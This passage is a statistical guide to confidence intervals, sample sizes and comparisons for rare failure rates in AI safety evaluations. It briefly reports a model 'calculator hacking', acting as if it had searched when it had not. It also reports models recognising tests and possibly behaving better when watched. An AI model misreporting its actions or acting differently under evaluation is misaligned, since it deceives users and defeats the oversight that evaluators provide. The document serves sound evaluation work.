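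The Jeffreys and mid-P limits also agree least closely here. The mid-P method counts half the probability of zero events, so its upper limit is the solution of (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which is 0.30%. That is 0.05 percentage points above the Jeffreys limit, compared with a difference of less than 0.02 points in condition B.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* cites such conflicts between neutral priors as a reason to use an informative one. It also warns that a deliberately cautious upper limit can backfire when someone uses it in a later calculation. Suppose an old model had 0 failures in 1,000 trials, and an evaluator takes the upper limit of 0.3% as its failure rate. If the new model then has 3 failures in 1,000 trials, the rate will seem unchanged, and the evaluator will miss a possible deterioration because the upper limit is a poor estimate of the old model's rate.

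### The lower Jeffreys limit

With no events in 1,000 trials, the unmodified Jeffreys formula still gives a lower limit above zero. This limit is the 2.5% point of Beta(0.5, 1000.5), which is about 0.00005%, or one in two million. Brown and colleagues replace it with 0 because otherwise coverage would fall to zero as the true rate approaches zero. For example, if the true rate were one in ten million, practically every batch would have no events, so practically every interval would start above the true rate.

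Replacing the lower limit with 0% adds back the 2.5% of posterior probability below the old limit and leaves the upper limit unchanged. The interval from 0% to 0.251% therefore holds 97.5% of the posterior, not 95%. An analyst could restore the 95% by lowering the upper limit to 0.19%, but at a true rate just above 0.19%, about 15% of batches have no events, and all of them would give an interval that ends below the true rate.

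### Where coverage drops

The deepest drops in coverage come at true rates so low that most batches contain no events. For the Wilson interval, the trouble is the lower limit for a single event, which is 0.0177% with 1,000 trials. At a true rate just below that, only a batch with no events gives an interval containing the true rate. The expected number of events is 0.1765, so coverage is

$$P(X=0) = (1-0.0001765)^{1000} = 83.8\%.$$

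When the true rate is just above 0.0177%, the interval for one event also contains it, and coverage jumps to 98.6%. Brown and colleagues give the same 0.838 as the limit for large n, so with more trials the drop occurs at a lower rate but stays about as deep.

Coverage of the Jeffreys interval drops in two places. The first drop has the same cause as Wilson's but is smaller, because the Jeffreys lower limit for one event is only 0.0108%. When the true rate is just below that limit, coverage is (1 − 0.000108)^1000, or 89.8%.

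The second is the drop in coverage to 90.5% just above 0.251%, the upper limit for no events. At that rate, 8.1% of batches have no events and give an interval entirely below the true rate, and another 1.4% have 7 or more events and give one entirely above it. With 250 trials, coverage drops to 88% because the interval for 6 events starts slightly above where the interval for no events ends, and both miss the rates in between. With 1,000 trials, these two intervals barely overlap.

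In the first two drops in coverage, the intervals that miss the true rate lie above it. In the last, a batch with no events makes the model look safer than it is, and this error occurs at more than three times the nominal rate of 2.5%. This drop matters more for safety evaluation, even though coverage falls further in the Wilson drop.

### Two repairs and their cost

Brown and colleagues propose a modified version of each interval. The *modified Jeffreys interval* uses the Clopper–Pearson upper limit when there are no events and sets the lower limit to 0 when there is one event. The *modified Wilson interval* reduces the lower limits for the smallest counts and leaves the upper limits unchanged. For x events in n trials, the new lower limit is λ/n, where λ is the expected count at which a Poisson distribution, the usual approximation for counts of rare events, gives fewer than x events 95%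 of the time. For counts of 1, 2 and 3, λ is 0.051, 0.355 and 0.818. Both modifications apply in mirror image near 100%.

| Events in 1,000 trials | Jeffreys | Modified Jeffreys | Wilson | Modified Wilson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0.251% | 0% to 0.368% | 0% to 0.383% | unchanged |
| 1 | 0.011% to 0.466% | 0% to 0.466% | 0.018% to 0.564% | 0.005% to 0.564% |
| 2 | 0.042% to 0.640% | unchanged | 0.055% to 0.726% | 0.036% to 0.726% |
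| 3 | 0.085% to 0.798% | unchanged | 0.102% to 0.878% | 0.082% to 0.878% |

The Wilson repair lengthens the interval by only 2% to 3% for counts of 1 to 3 and not at all for other low counts. In condition B, the ordinary Wilson interval too easily supported the claim that the model breaks its instruction more than once in 1,000 runs, and the repaired interval no longer supports it.

The Jeffreys repair lengthens the interval by 47% when there are no events and by 2% when there is one. For a behaviour with a true rate of 0.01%, about 90% of batches have no events, so their intervals are 47% longer. But the repair also raises the lowest coverage at 1,000 trials from 89.8% to about 92%.

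Agresti and Coull, commenting on the paper, thought it fairer to compare interval lengths after such repairs. When they did, the Wilson and Jeffreys intervals kept most of their advantage in length over the Agresti–Coull interval, though the modified Jeffreys interval was longer than the Agresti–Coull interval with fewer than 10 trials. Brown and colleagues said they felt "somewhat ambivalent" about the repairs and accepted that their choice was partly ad hoc. They could defend the Wilson repair because a Poisson approximation is clearly more accurate than a normal one for tiny counts, but they saw no similar justification for the Jeffreys repair.

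Raising the upper limit from 0.25% to 0.368% means it no longer has its usual Bayesian interpretation. Under the Jeffreys posterior, the probability that the true rate exceeds 0.368% is only 0.7%, rather than 2.5%. The change still seems worthwhile for a published safety result, because the choice of prior matters most when the count is zero, which is also when readers rely most on the upper limit. An evaluator who prefers the ordinary 0.25% limit should say that it depends on the prior.

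### Smoothed rates in OpenAI's deployment forecasts

A count of zero also causes problems when the rate is an input to another formula. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, had this problem at OpenAI when forecasting how often new models would misbehave in ChatGPT. They took real conversations with an earlier model, removed its last reply, and had the new model write a replacement. An automated grader then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, most of which occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 replies. After release, the researchers compared the forecasts with the rates in actual use.

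They measured the error of a forecast as a ratio, dividing the larger of the two rates by the smaller. If either rate is zero, the ratio is infinite or undefined. Their formal tests used a logarithmic score, which for a forecast p and K events in N replies is

$$-\big(K\log p + (N-K)\log(1-p)\big).$$

If the forecast is zero and the behaviour then occurs even once, this penalty is infinite. Williams and colleagues therefore replaced K/N with

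$$\frac{K+\tfrac12}{N+1},$$

which is the mean of the Jeffreys posterior. In the formal tests they smoothed the forecasts but scored them against the raw counts.

In condition A, the smoothed rate is 0.5/1,001, or 0.05%. This number alone doesn't show how precise the estimate is. The same 0.05% could come from 500 events in a million trials, with a Jeffreys interval of 0.046% to 0.055%. For 0 events in 1,000 trials, the interval is 0% to 0.25%. The study doesn't report Jeffreys intervals, and the error bars on its charts of misbehaviour rates show one binomial standard error.

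Smoothing can also create differences that aren't in the data. The study used about 200,000 conversations from one deployment and 700,000 from another. If neither had any events, the smoothed rates would still differ by a factor of 3.5, and that ratio would reflect only the sample sizes.

The forecasts had mixed success. Across 60 combinations of behaviour and release, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error as a factor of 1.5. When the rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, were right in 7 of 13.

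Three of those tests' six failures concerned extremist content. The tests found no unsafe replies from any model, so they predicted no change, but the rate in actual use rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 replies, fell to 0.8, then rose to 4.6.

The researchers' preregistered main hypotheses did less well. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was not more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's (p = 0.66). It beat forecasts based on the existing tests (p = 0.047), but only in an analysis corrected after the researchers saw the outcomes, so they don't treat the result as confirmatory.

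The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. If the forecast used about 200,000 conversations, it was based on about 3 events, and a Jeffreys interval would have had an upper limit near 4 per 100,000. The researchers attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulation and the real product, which no binomial interval accounts for.

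### A detection threshold of 0.003%

The third registered hypothesis was that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behaviour at a rate of about 0.003% or more. For 700,000 conversations, the rule of three would give a much lower threshold of about 0.0004%, but it assumes that someone would notice a single occurrence and that there is only one behaviour to look for.

Williams and colleagues assumed instead that their audit would reliably find a new behaviour only if it appeared at least 10 times in the sample. They also allowed for up to 10 new behaviours and wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any of them, which allows a 0.5% chance of missing each one. A behaviour needs an expected count of about 20 to have only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than 10 times. Twenty in 700,000 is 0.00286%, or about one in 35,000.

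The audit found no new behaviour in the GPT-5.4 conversations, as the hypothesis predicted. This supports the hypothesis only as far as the audit can detect new behaviours, and there is little evidence that it can. In a retrospective test, the audit would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but that is only one behaviour, and a fairly common one.

### What no events cannot show

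No number of trials without the behaviour can show that it is impossible, because a low enough nonzero rate could still have produced the same result. The Jeffreys posterior also can't support a rate of exactly zero, because it is a continuous distribution and gives no probability to any single value.

The strength of the evidence from a clean batch depends on the rates being compared. Kaur measures it with a likelihood ratio, the probability of the result under one rate divided by its probability under another. In 1,000 trials, a clean batch is about 150 times as probable at a true rate of 0.5% as at 1%, but only 1.6 times as probable at 0.05% as at 0.1%. Condition A's result is therefore strong evidence against a rate of 1% but almost no evidence about whether a rate of 0.1% has been halved.

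The limit for a count of zero also assumes that the scorer missed no events. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises checking how thoroughly a study looked for harm before accepting that it found none. If a scorer detects only half of the events, the Clopper–Pearson limit in condition A applies to the rate of detected events, and the limit on the true rate doubles to 0.74%.

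Rounding can also hide events, since a published "0%" may mean as many as 4 events in 1,000, for which the Jeffreys upper limit is 0.95%. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), which audits zero and near-zero results from AI developers, also criticizes percentages published without a denominator. It found that the developers count different things. One reported repeated runs of a single task, while others counted a task as a success if any of up to 30 attempts succeeded. The rule of three doesn't apply to all of these results in the same way.

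Finally, the limit applies only to the prompts and settings in the evaluation, and it is too low even for those if the 1,000 runs reuse a few prompts from a larger set. Kaur argues that it doesn't carry over to other prompts. Suppose the model fails only on one type of request, which is almost absent from the test but makes up most of what users send. The test will then show no failures, but the model will fail often in use. To rule this out, evaluators need some reason to think that the test prompts resemble the real ones.

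Test prompts often don't resemble what real users send. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found the test prompts about three times as similar to each other as to the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how well the test prompts represent real attacks.

Models can often distinguish tests from real use as well. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of those from real conversations. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, observing no failures in 1,000 trials of a recognisable test does not give an upper bound on its failure rate in real use.

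## How the number of trials sets precision

For a behaviour that occurs about half the time, 1,000 trials measure the rate to within about three percentage points. For a rare behaviour, the same number gives a much shorter interval, but its upper limit can be many times its lower limit. The number of trials an evaluator needs depends on whether the interval's width in percentage points or the ratio between its limits matters more.

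### From a half-width to a number of trials

The half-width of the Wald interval is 1.96 standard errors. Write h for the half-width the evaluator wants, as a proportion, and use the true rate p in the standard error:

$$h = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Squaring both sides and solving for n gives the usual sample-size formula:

$$n \approx \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{h^2}.$$

The formula requires a guess at p, the rate the evaluator is trying to measure. A cautious evaluator can use 50%, because p(1 − p) is largest there and any other true rate gives a shorter interval. For a half-width of three percentage points, the formula then gives 3.8416 × 0.25/0.0009, or about 1,067 trials. This is one reason to run about a thousand trials, and opinion pollsters often interview about a thousand people for the same reason.

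The interval's width is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of trials. Halving the width therefore takes about four times as many trials, and ten times as many trials make the interval only about three times shorter. At an observed rate of 50%, the half-width is 9.8 percentage points with 100 trials, 3.1 with 1,000 and 0.98 with 10,000.

The Wald formula is good enough for planning when the evaluator expects plenty of events and non-events, even if the final report uses another interval. For rare behaviours, it can give far too few trials. If the true rate is 1% and the evaluator wants a half-width of three percentage points, the formula gives about 42 trials. A batch of 42 would contain no events 66% of the time, and a half-width three times the rate would be of little use anyway.

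The following table gives 95% Jeffreys intervals. Two cells are empty because an observed rate of 0.1% requires at least 1,000 trials.

| Trials | Observed rate 50% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40.3% to 59.7% | 5.3% to 17.0% | 0.11% to 4.58% | – |
| 300 | 44.4% to 55.6% | 7.0% to 13.8% | 0.28% to 2.64% | – |
| 1,000 | 46.9% to 53.1% | 8.3% to 12.0% | 0.52% to 1.77% | 0.011% to 0.466% |
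| 3,000 | 48.2% to 51.8% | 9.0% to 11.1% | 0.69% to 1.40% | 0.028% to 0.267% |
| 10,000 | 49.0% to 51.0% | 9.4% to 10.6% | 0.82% to 1.21% | 0.051% to 0.177% |

The square-root law holds closely in the first two columns. The interval shrinks slightly faster when there are only a few events. At an observed rate of 0.1%, going from 1,000 to 10,000 trials makes the interval 3.6 times shorter, compared with 3.2 times under the law.

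### Absolute and relative precision

In the row for 1,000 trials, the intervals shrink from 6.2 percentage points to less than half a point as the rate falls, but they grow relative to the rate. At an observed rate of 0.1%, the upper limit is 43 times the lower one, so half-widths alone are a misleading measure of precision for rare behaviours.

Dividing the half-width by the rate gives the relative half-width:

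$$\frac{h}{p} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}} \approx \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{x}}.$$

The last step replaces the expected number of events, np, with the observed number x, and drops 1 − p because it is close to 1 for a rare behaviour. The number of trials then affects the relative half-width only by changing the number of events. Ten events give a relative half-width of about 62%, whether they came from 1,000 trials or a million, and 100 events give about 20%.

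For small counts the symmetric ± figure is misleading, and the Jeffreys limits, written as multiples of the observed rate, are more informative:

| Events | Approximate relative half-width | Jeffreys limits as multiples of the observed rate | Trials needed on average if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±196% | 0.11 to 4.7 | 1,000 |
| 3 | ±113% | 0.28 to 2.7 | 3,000 |
| 10 | ±62% | 0.51 to 1.8 | 10,000 |
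| 30 | ±36% | 0.69 to 1.4 | 30,000 |
| 100 | ±20% | 0.82 to 1.2 | 100,000 |

The invented evaluation shows why both kinds of precision matter. The interval for condition B, with 3 events in 1,000 trials, is less than an eighth as long as the interval for condition D, with 500. If the developer expects a million conversations like those in the test, the interval for condition D runs from 469,000 to 531,000 overlong replies, so the developer knows roughly how many to expect. The interval for condition B runs from about 850 to 8,000 failures, so a team reviewing each one by hand can't tell whether it needs one reviewer or nine.

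Absolute precision is enough for someone who only has to know that the rate is below some tolerable level. Relative precision matters when the evaluator will multiply the rate by a large number of uses, or wants to know whether a rare failure has become twice as common. (Separating two conditions takes more trials than measuring either of them alone.)

### The chance of seeing the behaviour at all

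A rare behaviour may not appear at all in 1,000 trials, so an evaluator should consider the chance of seeing it before considering how precisely the trials would measure its rate. If the behaviour occurs with probability p in each trial, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent trials is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With 1,000 trials, this chance is 63% at a true rate of 0.1% and 95% at 0.3%. It is under 10% at 0.01%, a rate that would still produce about 100 failures in a million conversations.

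If the true rate is p, an evaluator needs about 3/p trials for a 95% chance of seeing at least one event. This is the rule of three solved for the number of trials, and it gives 3,000 trials for a rate of 0.1% and 30,000 for 0.01%.

Seeing an event a few times doesn't measure its rate precisely. If four evaluators each run 1,000 trials at a true rate of 0.1%, they could easily get 0, 0, 1 and 2 events. Two of them might then report that the model never shows the behaviour, and another might report twice the true rate. Printing the Jeffreys intervals would help because all four contain the true rate.

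### A planning example

Suppose the developer of the invented model will tolerate an overlong reply in at most 1% of conversations. It will release the model if the upper limit of the 95% Jeffreys interval is below 1%. A small pilot suggests that the true rate is about 0.3%. How many trials should the evaluator run to give a model with that rate at least a 90% chance of passing?

For each possible number of trials, the evaluator finds the largest count whose upper limit is below 1%, then uses the binomial formula to calculate the chance of getting that count or fewer.

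| Trials | Most events allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.3% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 56% | 4.0% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 82% | 2.9% |
| 1,250 | 6 | 91% | 3.4% |
| 2,000 | 11 | 98% | 2.1% |

The developer therefore needs about 1,250 trials. With 1,000, a model that comfortably meets the standard would fail the test nearly one time in five because the batch contained 5 or more events by chance. The last column doesn't fall steadily because the allowed count must be a whole number. If the developer insists on at most a 2.5% chance of releasing a model whose true rate is 1%, using the Clopper–Pearson limit guarantees this but requires somewhat more trials.

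The required number of trials depends heavily on the rate estimated from the pilot. If the true rate is 0.5% instead of 0.3%, the evaluator needs about 3,200 trials for the same 90% chance, because the true rate is closer to the threshold. A pilot of 100 or 200 runs is too small to distinguish 0.3% from 0.5%, so it would be wise to calculate the number for both rates and use the larger one if the budget allows.

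The number of trials needed also depends on the purpose of the measurement. With 1,250 trials and a true rate of 0.3%, the evaluator expects fewer than four events. That is enough to put the rate below 1% but leaves its exact value very uncertain. Estimating the rate to within about 20% of its value would require roughly 96 events, or about 32,000 trials.

Calculations like this are a form of *power analysis*, which means working out before a study how likely it is to give a clear answer. Miller recommends power analysis to check whether an evaluation, or a random subset of one, can test the hypothesis of interest.

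### Adding trials until the result looks clear

Adding trials after a bad result but stopping after a good one gives a bad model extra chances to pass. For example, an evaluator might see 5 events in 1,000 trials, one too many for the 1% rule, then run another 1,000 and check again.

A model whose true rate is exactly 1% should nominally pass 2.5% of the time, and it passes 2.9% of the time after the first 1,000 trials. If the evaluator responds to a failure by adding 1,000 trials and applying the rule to all 2,000, allowing up to 11 events, the chance that the model has passed by then is 4.2%. With a third batch, and up to 19 events allowed in 3,000 trials, the chance rises to 5.2%, about twice the nominal figure, even though each interval is calculated with the correct formula.

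This also happens with common behaviours. If the true rate is 50% and the evaluator checks a 95% interval after every 200 trials up to 1,000, at least one of the five intervals excludes 50% about 14% of the time. An evaluator who keeps running trials and checking without limit is certain to eventually get an interval that excludes the true rate.

If an evaluator stops early, the interval still holds 95% of the posterior probability under the Beta(1/2, 1/2) prior, which may be enough for a Bayesian. But the evaluator can no longer claim the coverage that readers of a "95% confidence interval" expect.

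The simplest remedy is to choose n from the pilot batch, run a fresh batch of that size, and compute the interval from the fresh batch alone. This wastes the pilot data but keeps the interval's ordinary coverage.

When trials are expensive, the evaluator can plan several looks at the data in advance and use a stricter threshold at each. *A/B Power Calculator*, a guide to planning online experiments, describes two well-known schemes. Pocock's scheme uses the same threshold at every look, which makes early stopping easier but requires stronger evidence at the end. With five equally spaced looks, that threshold is about 2.41 instead of the usual 1.96. The O'Brien–Fleming scheme makes it very hard to stop early but keeps the last threshold close to the usual one. With the same five looks, its threshold falls from about 4.56 at the first to 2.04 at the last. The guide implements both schemes only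 approximately and recommends dedicated software for real use.

These thresholds assume a roughly normal estimate, which is a poor assumption with 3 events. A cruder method that works for rare behaviours divides the permitted error among the looks and uses exact binomial probabilities. With three looks, the 2.5% error on the upper limit becomes 0.83% at each. The developer in the example would then release the model after at most 2 events in 1,000 trials, 9 in 2,000 or 17 in 3,000. A model with a true rate of 1% passes at most 2.5% of the time in total, because the chances of error at the three looks add up to no more than that. A model with a true rate of 0.3% passes at the first look 42% of the time and by the second about 92% of the time, so the evaluator can often stop early when the true rate is this low.

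Someone who wants to check the results after every trial can use a *confidence sequence*. This is a series of intervals, one for each number of trials, with a 95% probability that all of them contain the true rate. The intervals are wider than ordinary ones because they must allow for stopping at any point.

### Official guidance in 2026

Two official documents from 2026 advise evaluators on trial numbers and uncertainty. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released the first, the draft NIST AI 800-2, on 30 January. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) wrote it for technical staff who test language models with automated benchmarks. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, adoption is voluntary, and the public could comment until 31 March.

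*NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that CAISI recommends quantifying uncertainty with confidence intervals or standard errors and not generalizing beyond what a benchmark covers. The draft treats the number of trials per test item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. It distinguishes variation due to sampling a model's answers from variation due to the choice of test items. Running the same prompts more times reduces only the variation due to sampling answers.

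Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) objects that repeated runs should be a basic requirement, since they also show how consistent a model is. Two models can succeed equally often overall even if one always fails the same tasks and the other fails different tasks each time. A developer can fix the first model's failures much more easily. The Princeton researchers used five runs per task in their own work. Five runs can reveal gross inconsistency but will usually miss a failure that occurs once in 300 runs of a task.

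The second document is *Best Practice*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. *Best Practice* advises evaluators to run several trials per item, balance that number against the budget, and record the choice. It recommends using power analysis, where possible, to choose the number of items. It also recommends agreeing on the research approach before collecting data, which would help prevent the stopping problem if the plan included the number of trials.

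The Network accepts standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals as measures of uncertainty, so a Jeffreys interval qualifies whether it is called a confidence interval or a credible interval. But the Network's guidance is largely about capabilities, and it explicitly excludes *propensity evaluations*, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way and so produce behaviour rates. The advice on trials and uncertainty still makes sense for these evaluations, but an evaluator can't cite the guidance as an official standard for them.

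NIST AI 800-2 still seems to be a draft. The Network's document cites the initial public version, and a brief search in December 2026 found no final one. CAISI has since become CAISSI, the name used in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announces another draft from the centre, open for comment from 24 November to 22 February. "Uplift" studies measure how much an AI system improves people's ability to carry out a task, not how often a model misbehaves.

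In February NIST also published a more technical report, AI 800-3, which applies generalized linear mixed models to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. Mixed models can represent differences between test items as well as chance variation between runs. NIST found that they often quantify uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

The Network sets no minimum number of trials and doesn't choose between Wald, Wilson and Jeffreys intervals. Accepting any standard error is risky for rare behaviours, because the usual formula gives condition A a standard error of zero. The Network asks for "appropriate" uncertainty quantification, which arguably rules out using that formula here, but an evaluator has to know already that it fails in such cases.

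## Comparing two or more conditions

Evaluators often want to know whether two rates differ, for example whether a new prompt has made a failure less common. This requires an interval or test for the difference itself, because a separate 95% interval for each condition describes only the uncertainty in that condition's rate. With 1,000 trials per condition, an evaluator has a good chance of detecting a difference of about six percentage points between rates near 50%. For rare behaviours, the detectable difference is smaller in percentage points but much larger relative to the rate.

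### Why overlapping intervals mislead

Suppose the evaluator rewords the message in condition D, and the model then breaks its instruction 550 times in 1,000, up from 500. The Jeffreys interval is 46.9% to 53.1% before the rewording and 51.9% to 58.1% after it. The two intervals overlap by more than a percentage point, so a reader comparing error bars on a chart might conclude that the rewording made no difference.

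But the variances of independent estimates add, so the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{1.58^2+1.57^2}=2.23 \text{ percentage points.}$$

The difference is 5 points, with a 95% interval of about 0.6 to 9.4 points. The interval excludes zero, and the usual test gives p = 0.025.

Two 95% intervals are separate only if the estimates differ by more than 1.96 times the sum of their standard errors. A test at the 5% level requires a difference of only 1.96 times the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors. When the standard errors are equal, the first requirement is √2 times as large as the second, or 2.77 standard errors of the difference, so two conditions with the same true rate would produce separate intervals only about 0.6% of the time. Similarly, in simulations in *Contrasting Diversity Values*, a paper for ecologists, 95% intervals for samples from identical populations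 overlapped 99.5% of the time. Intervals at the 84% level came closest to reproducing a 5% test, but they would be an odd choice for readers who also want to know each rate.

If two 95% intervals don't overlap, the p-value for the difference is below 5%, but *Measuring Coverage in MNCH*, a paper on health surveys, notes that the converse is false. Intervals can overlap even when the p-value is below 5%. *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution* includes the mistake of treating overlap as proof of no significant difference in a list of standard misreadings.

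Comparing each condition with a threshold is no better. Under the developer's 1% rule, a model passes with 4 events in 1,000 trials and fails with 5, but one extra event does not show that the second model is worse.

### The cost of requiring separate intervals

Hariri and colleagues recommend not declaring a winner between language models when their credible intervals overlap. This rule is easy to apply and rarely produces a false winner, but it misses many real differences. If the true rates are 50% and 55%, with 1,000 trials each, a test at the 5% significance level detects the difference 61% of the time, and the overlap rule only 30% of the time. To reach 80% power, the rule would need about two-thirds more trials than the test.

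For its rankings, the same paper uses a much less strict rule. It divides the difference between two models' estimates by the standard error of that difference and separates neighbouring models if the result exceeds 1.645. This rule would separate two equally good models about 10% of the time, compared with 0.6% for the overlap rule. In one of the paper's simulations, two models with true success rates of 60.8% and 62.1% on 30 questions needed about 199 runs per question to reach 1.645, and 285 to reach 1.96. The overlap rule would require about 570. Using the overlap rule, as the paper's introduction advises, will therefore produce far more ties than appear in its tables.

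The overlap rule's one advantage is that its error rate is low enough to cover about nine comparisons with a total error rate of 5%. But an evaluator who wants that protection can instead choose an error rate to suit the actual number of comparisons.

### Newcombe's interval for a difference

Robert Newcombe's method builds an interval for the difference from the two separate intervals. Call the observed rates p̂₁ and p̂₂, with Wilson limits l₁ to u₁ and l₂ to u₂. The difference p₂ − p₁ is smallest when the second rate is near its lower limit and the first is near its upper limit, so those two limits determine the lower end:

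$$\text{lower}=(\hat p_2-\hat p_1)-\sqrt{(\hat p_2-l_2)^2+(u_1-\hat p_1)^2}$$

$$\text{upper}=(\hat p_2-\hat p_1)+\sqrt{(u_2-\hat p_2)^2+(\hat p_1-l_1)^2}$$

The method treats the distance from each estimate to its limit as 1.96 standard errors, and combines the two distances by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. The Wilson intervals are 0% to 0.383% for A (0 events) and 0.102% to 0.878% for B (3 events). The interval for B's rate minus A's runs from 0.30 − √(0.198² + 0.383²) = −0.13 to 0.88 percentage points.

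The same construction with Jeffreys limits gives −0.03 to 0.80 points. This interval only just includes zero because the Jeffreys upper limit for condition A is low. With the modified Jeffreys limit of 0.368% for a count of zero, the lower end is again −0.13 points.

Newcombe's formula needs only four limits, and statsmodels provides it in the function `confint_proportions_2indep`. Bowyer and colleagues are therefore a little unfair when they object that the method is harder to implement than a Bayesian interval and missing from standard libraries.

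### Drawing from two posteriors

Someone who already reports Jeffreys intervals can get the difference directly from the two posteriors. The evaluator draws a rate at random from each posterior, subtracts one from the other, repeats this many times, and takes the 2.5% and 97.5% points of the differences:

```python
import numpy as np
rng = np.random.default_rng(1)
a = rng.beta(0 + 0.5, 1000 - 0 + 0.5, 1_000_000)
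b = rng.beta(3 + 0.5, 1000 - 3 + 0.5, 1_000_000)
print(np.percentile(b - a, [2.5, 97.5]))
print(np.mean(b > a))
```

The interval is about −0.02 to 0.76 points. Bowyer and colleagues recommend this method for small evaluations, with uniform priors and 2,000 draws. Many more draws are worthwhile for rare behaviours, because with 2,000 the upper limit here would vary by about 0.02 points between runs of the code.

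Dividing one condition's draws by the other's, instead of subtracting them, gives an interval for the ratio of the two rates. For rare behaviours, this ratio is often more informative than the difference. Condition C has 20 events and condition B has 3, and the interval for the ratio of C's rate to B's runs from about 2.2 to 25.

The last line of the code gives a 96.7% posterior probability that B's true rate is higher than A's. This is less decisive than it sounds, because the probability is about 94% with uniform priors, and both figures assume that knowing one rate would tell us nothing about the other, which is doubtful for two wordings of the same message.

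### Fisher's exact test

Fisher's exact test takes the total number of events as given and asks how they would be divided between the conditions if the condition made no difference. A and B have 3 events in 2,000 trials. The probability that all three would fall in B is

$$\frac{1000}{2000}\times\frac{999}{1999}\times\frac{998}{1998}=12.5\%.$$

The opposite result, with all three in A, is equally improbable, so the two-sided p-value is 0.25.

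Each further event in B roughly halves the p-value. With no events in A, 5 events in B give p = 0.062 and 6 give p = 0.031. So when one condition has no events in 1,000 trials, the other needs at least 6 for a two-sided p-value below 0.05. The Wilson intervals for 0 and 6 events still overlap (0% to 0.38% and 0.28% to 1.30%).

| Method | A and B (0 and 3 events) | B and C (3 and 20 events) |
|---|---|---|
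| Newcombe, Wilson limits | −0.13 to 0.88 points | 0.79 to 2.79 points |
| Newcombe, Jeffreys limits | −0.03 to 0.80 points | 0.81 to 2.73 points |
| Draws from Jeffreys posteriors | −0.02 to 0.76 points | 0.81 to 2.71 points |
| Fisher's exact test | p = 0.25 | p = 0.0005 |

All four methods find a clear difference between B and C and none between A and B, but they disagree in closer cases. The interval from the Jeffreys posteriors excludes zero once B has 4 events, while Fisher's test requires 6. If both true rates were 0.25%, the posterior interval would wrongly exclude zero in just under 5% of comparisons. Fisher's test would wrongly find a difference in about 0.9%, so it is much stricter than its nominal 5% level when events are few.

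A 1969 result by Patricia Altham, which Bowyer and colleagues cite, explains why. The one-sided Fisher p-value equals a Bayesian probability calculated with priors that favour a difference in the opposite direction to the one observed. Here, the priors add one event to A and one non-event to B. The posterior probability that A has the higher rate is then 12.5%, compared with 3.3% under the Jeffreys priors.

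Fisher's test is a sensible choice when a false alarm would be a serious problem. Otherwise an interval is more useful, because a p-value of 0.25 doesn't indicate how large the difference could be. Here, B's rate could easily be 0.7 percentage points higher than A's.

### What 1,000 trials per condition can detect

The *power* of a test is its probability of detecting a difference of a given size. If the true difference is exactly 1.96 standard errors, the estimate will fall short of the threshold about half the time, so the power is only 50%. For 80% power, the true difference must be larger by another 0.84 standard errors:

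$$p_2-p_1\approx 2.80\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}.$$

For rates near 50% and 1,000 trials per condition, this is 2.80 × 2.24, or about 6.3 percentage points. The evaluator in the earlier example was therefore somewhat lucky to detect a 5-point difference.

If the first condition has a true rate of 1%, the second must have a rate of about 2.7%, or 2.8% with Fisher's exact test. This difference is much smaller in percentage points than the one near 50%, but it makes the failure almost three times as common, so an evaluator could easily miss a doubling.

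Improvements are harder still, since a rate of 1% can fall by at most one point. If a fix reduces the true rate from 1% to 0.1%, Fisher's test detects the improvement only about 75% of the time. The formula can also be solved for n:

| True rates | Trials per condition for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 50% and 60% | 390 |
| 50% and 55% | 1,560 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 |
| 1% and 0.5% | 4,700 |
| 0.3% and 0.6% | 7,800 |

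For the last three rows, Fisher's test requires nearly a tenth more trials. A study with 1,000 trials per condition should therefore not present "no significant difference" between two rare behaviours as showing that their rates are similar.

### Many conditions at once

If an evaluation reports 20 independent intervals, each with 95% coverage, the probability that at least one misses its true rate is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. This probability can be higher for rare behaviours. If all 20 true rates are 0.3%, where the Jeffreys interval's coverage is 91.7%, the probability is 82%.

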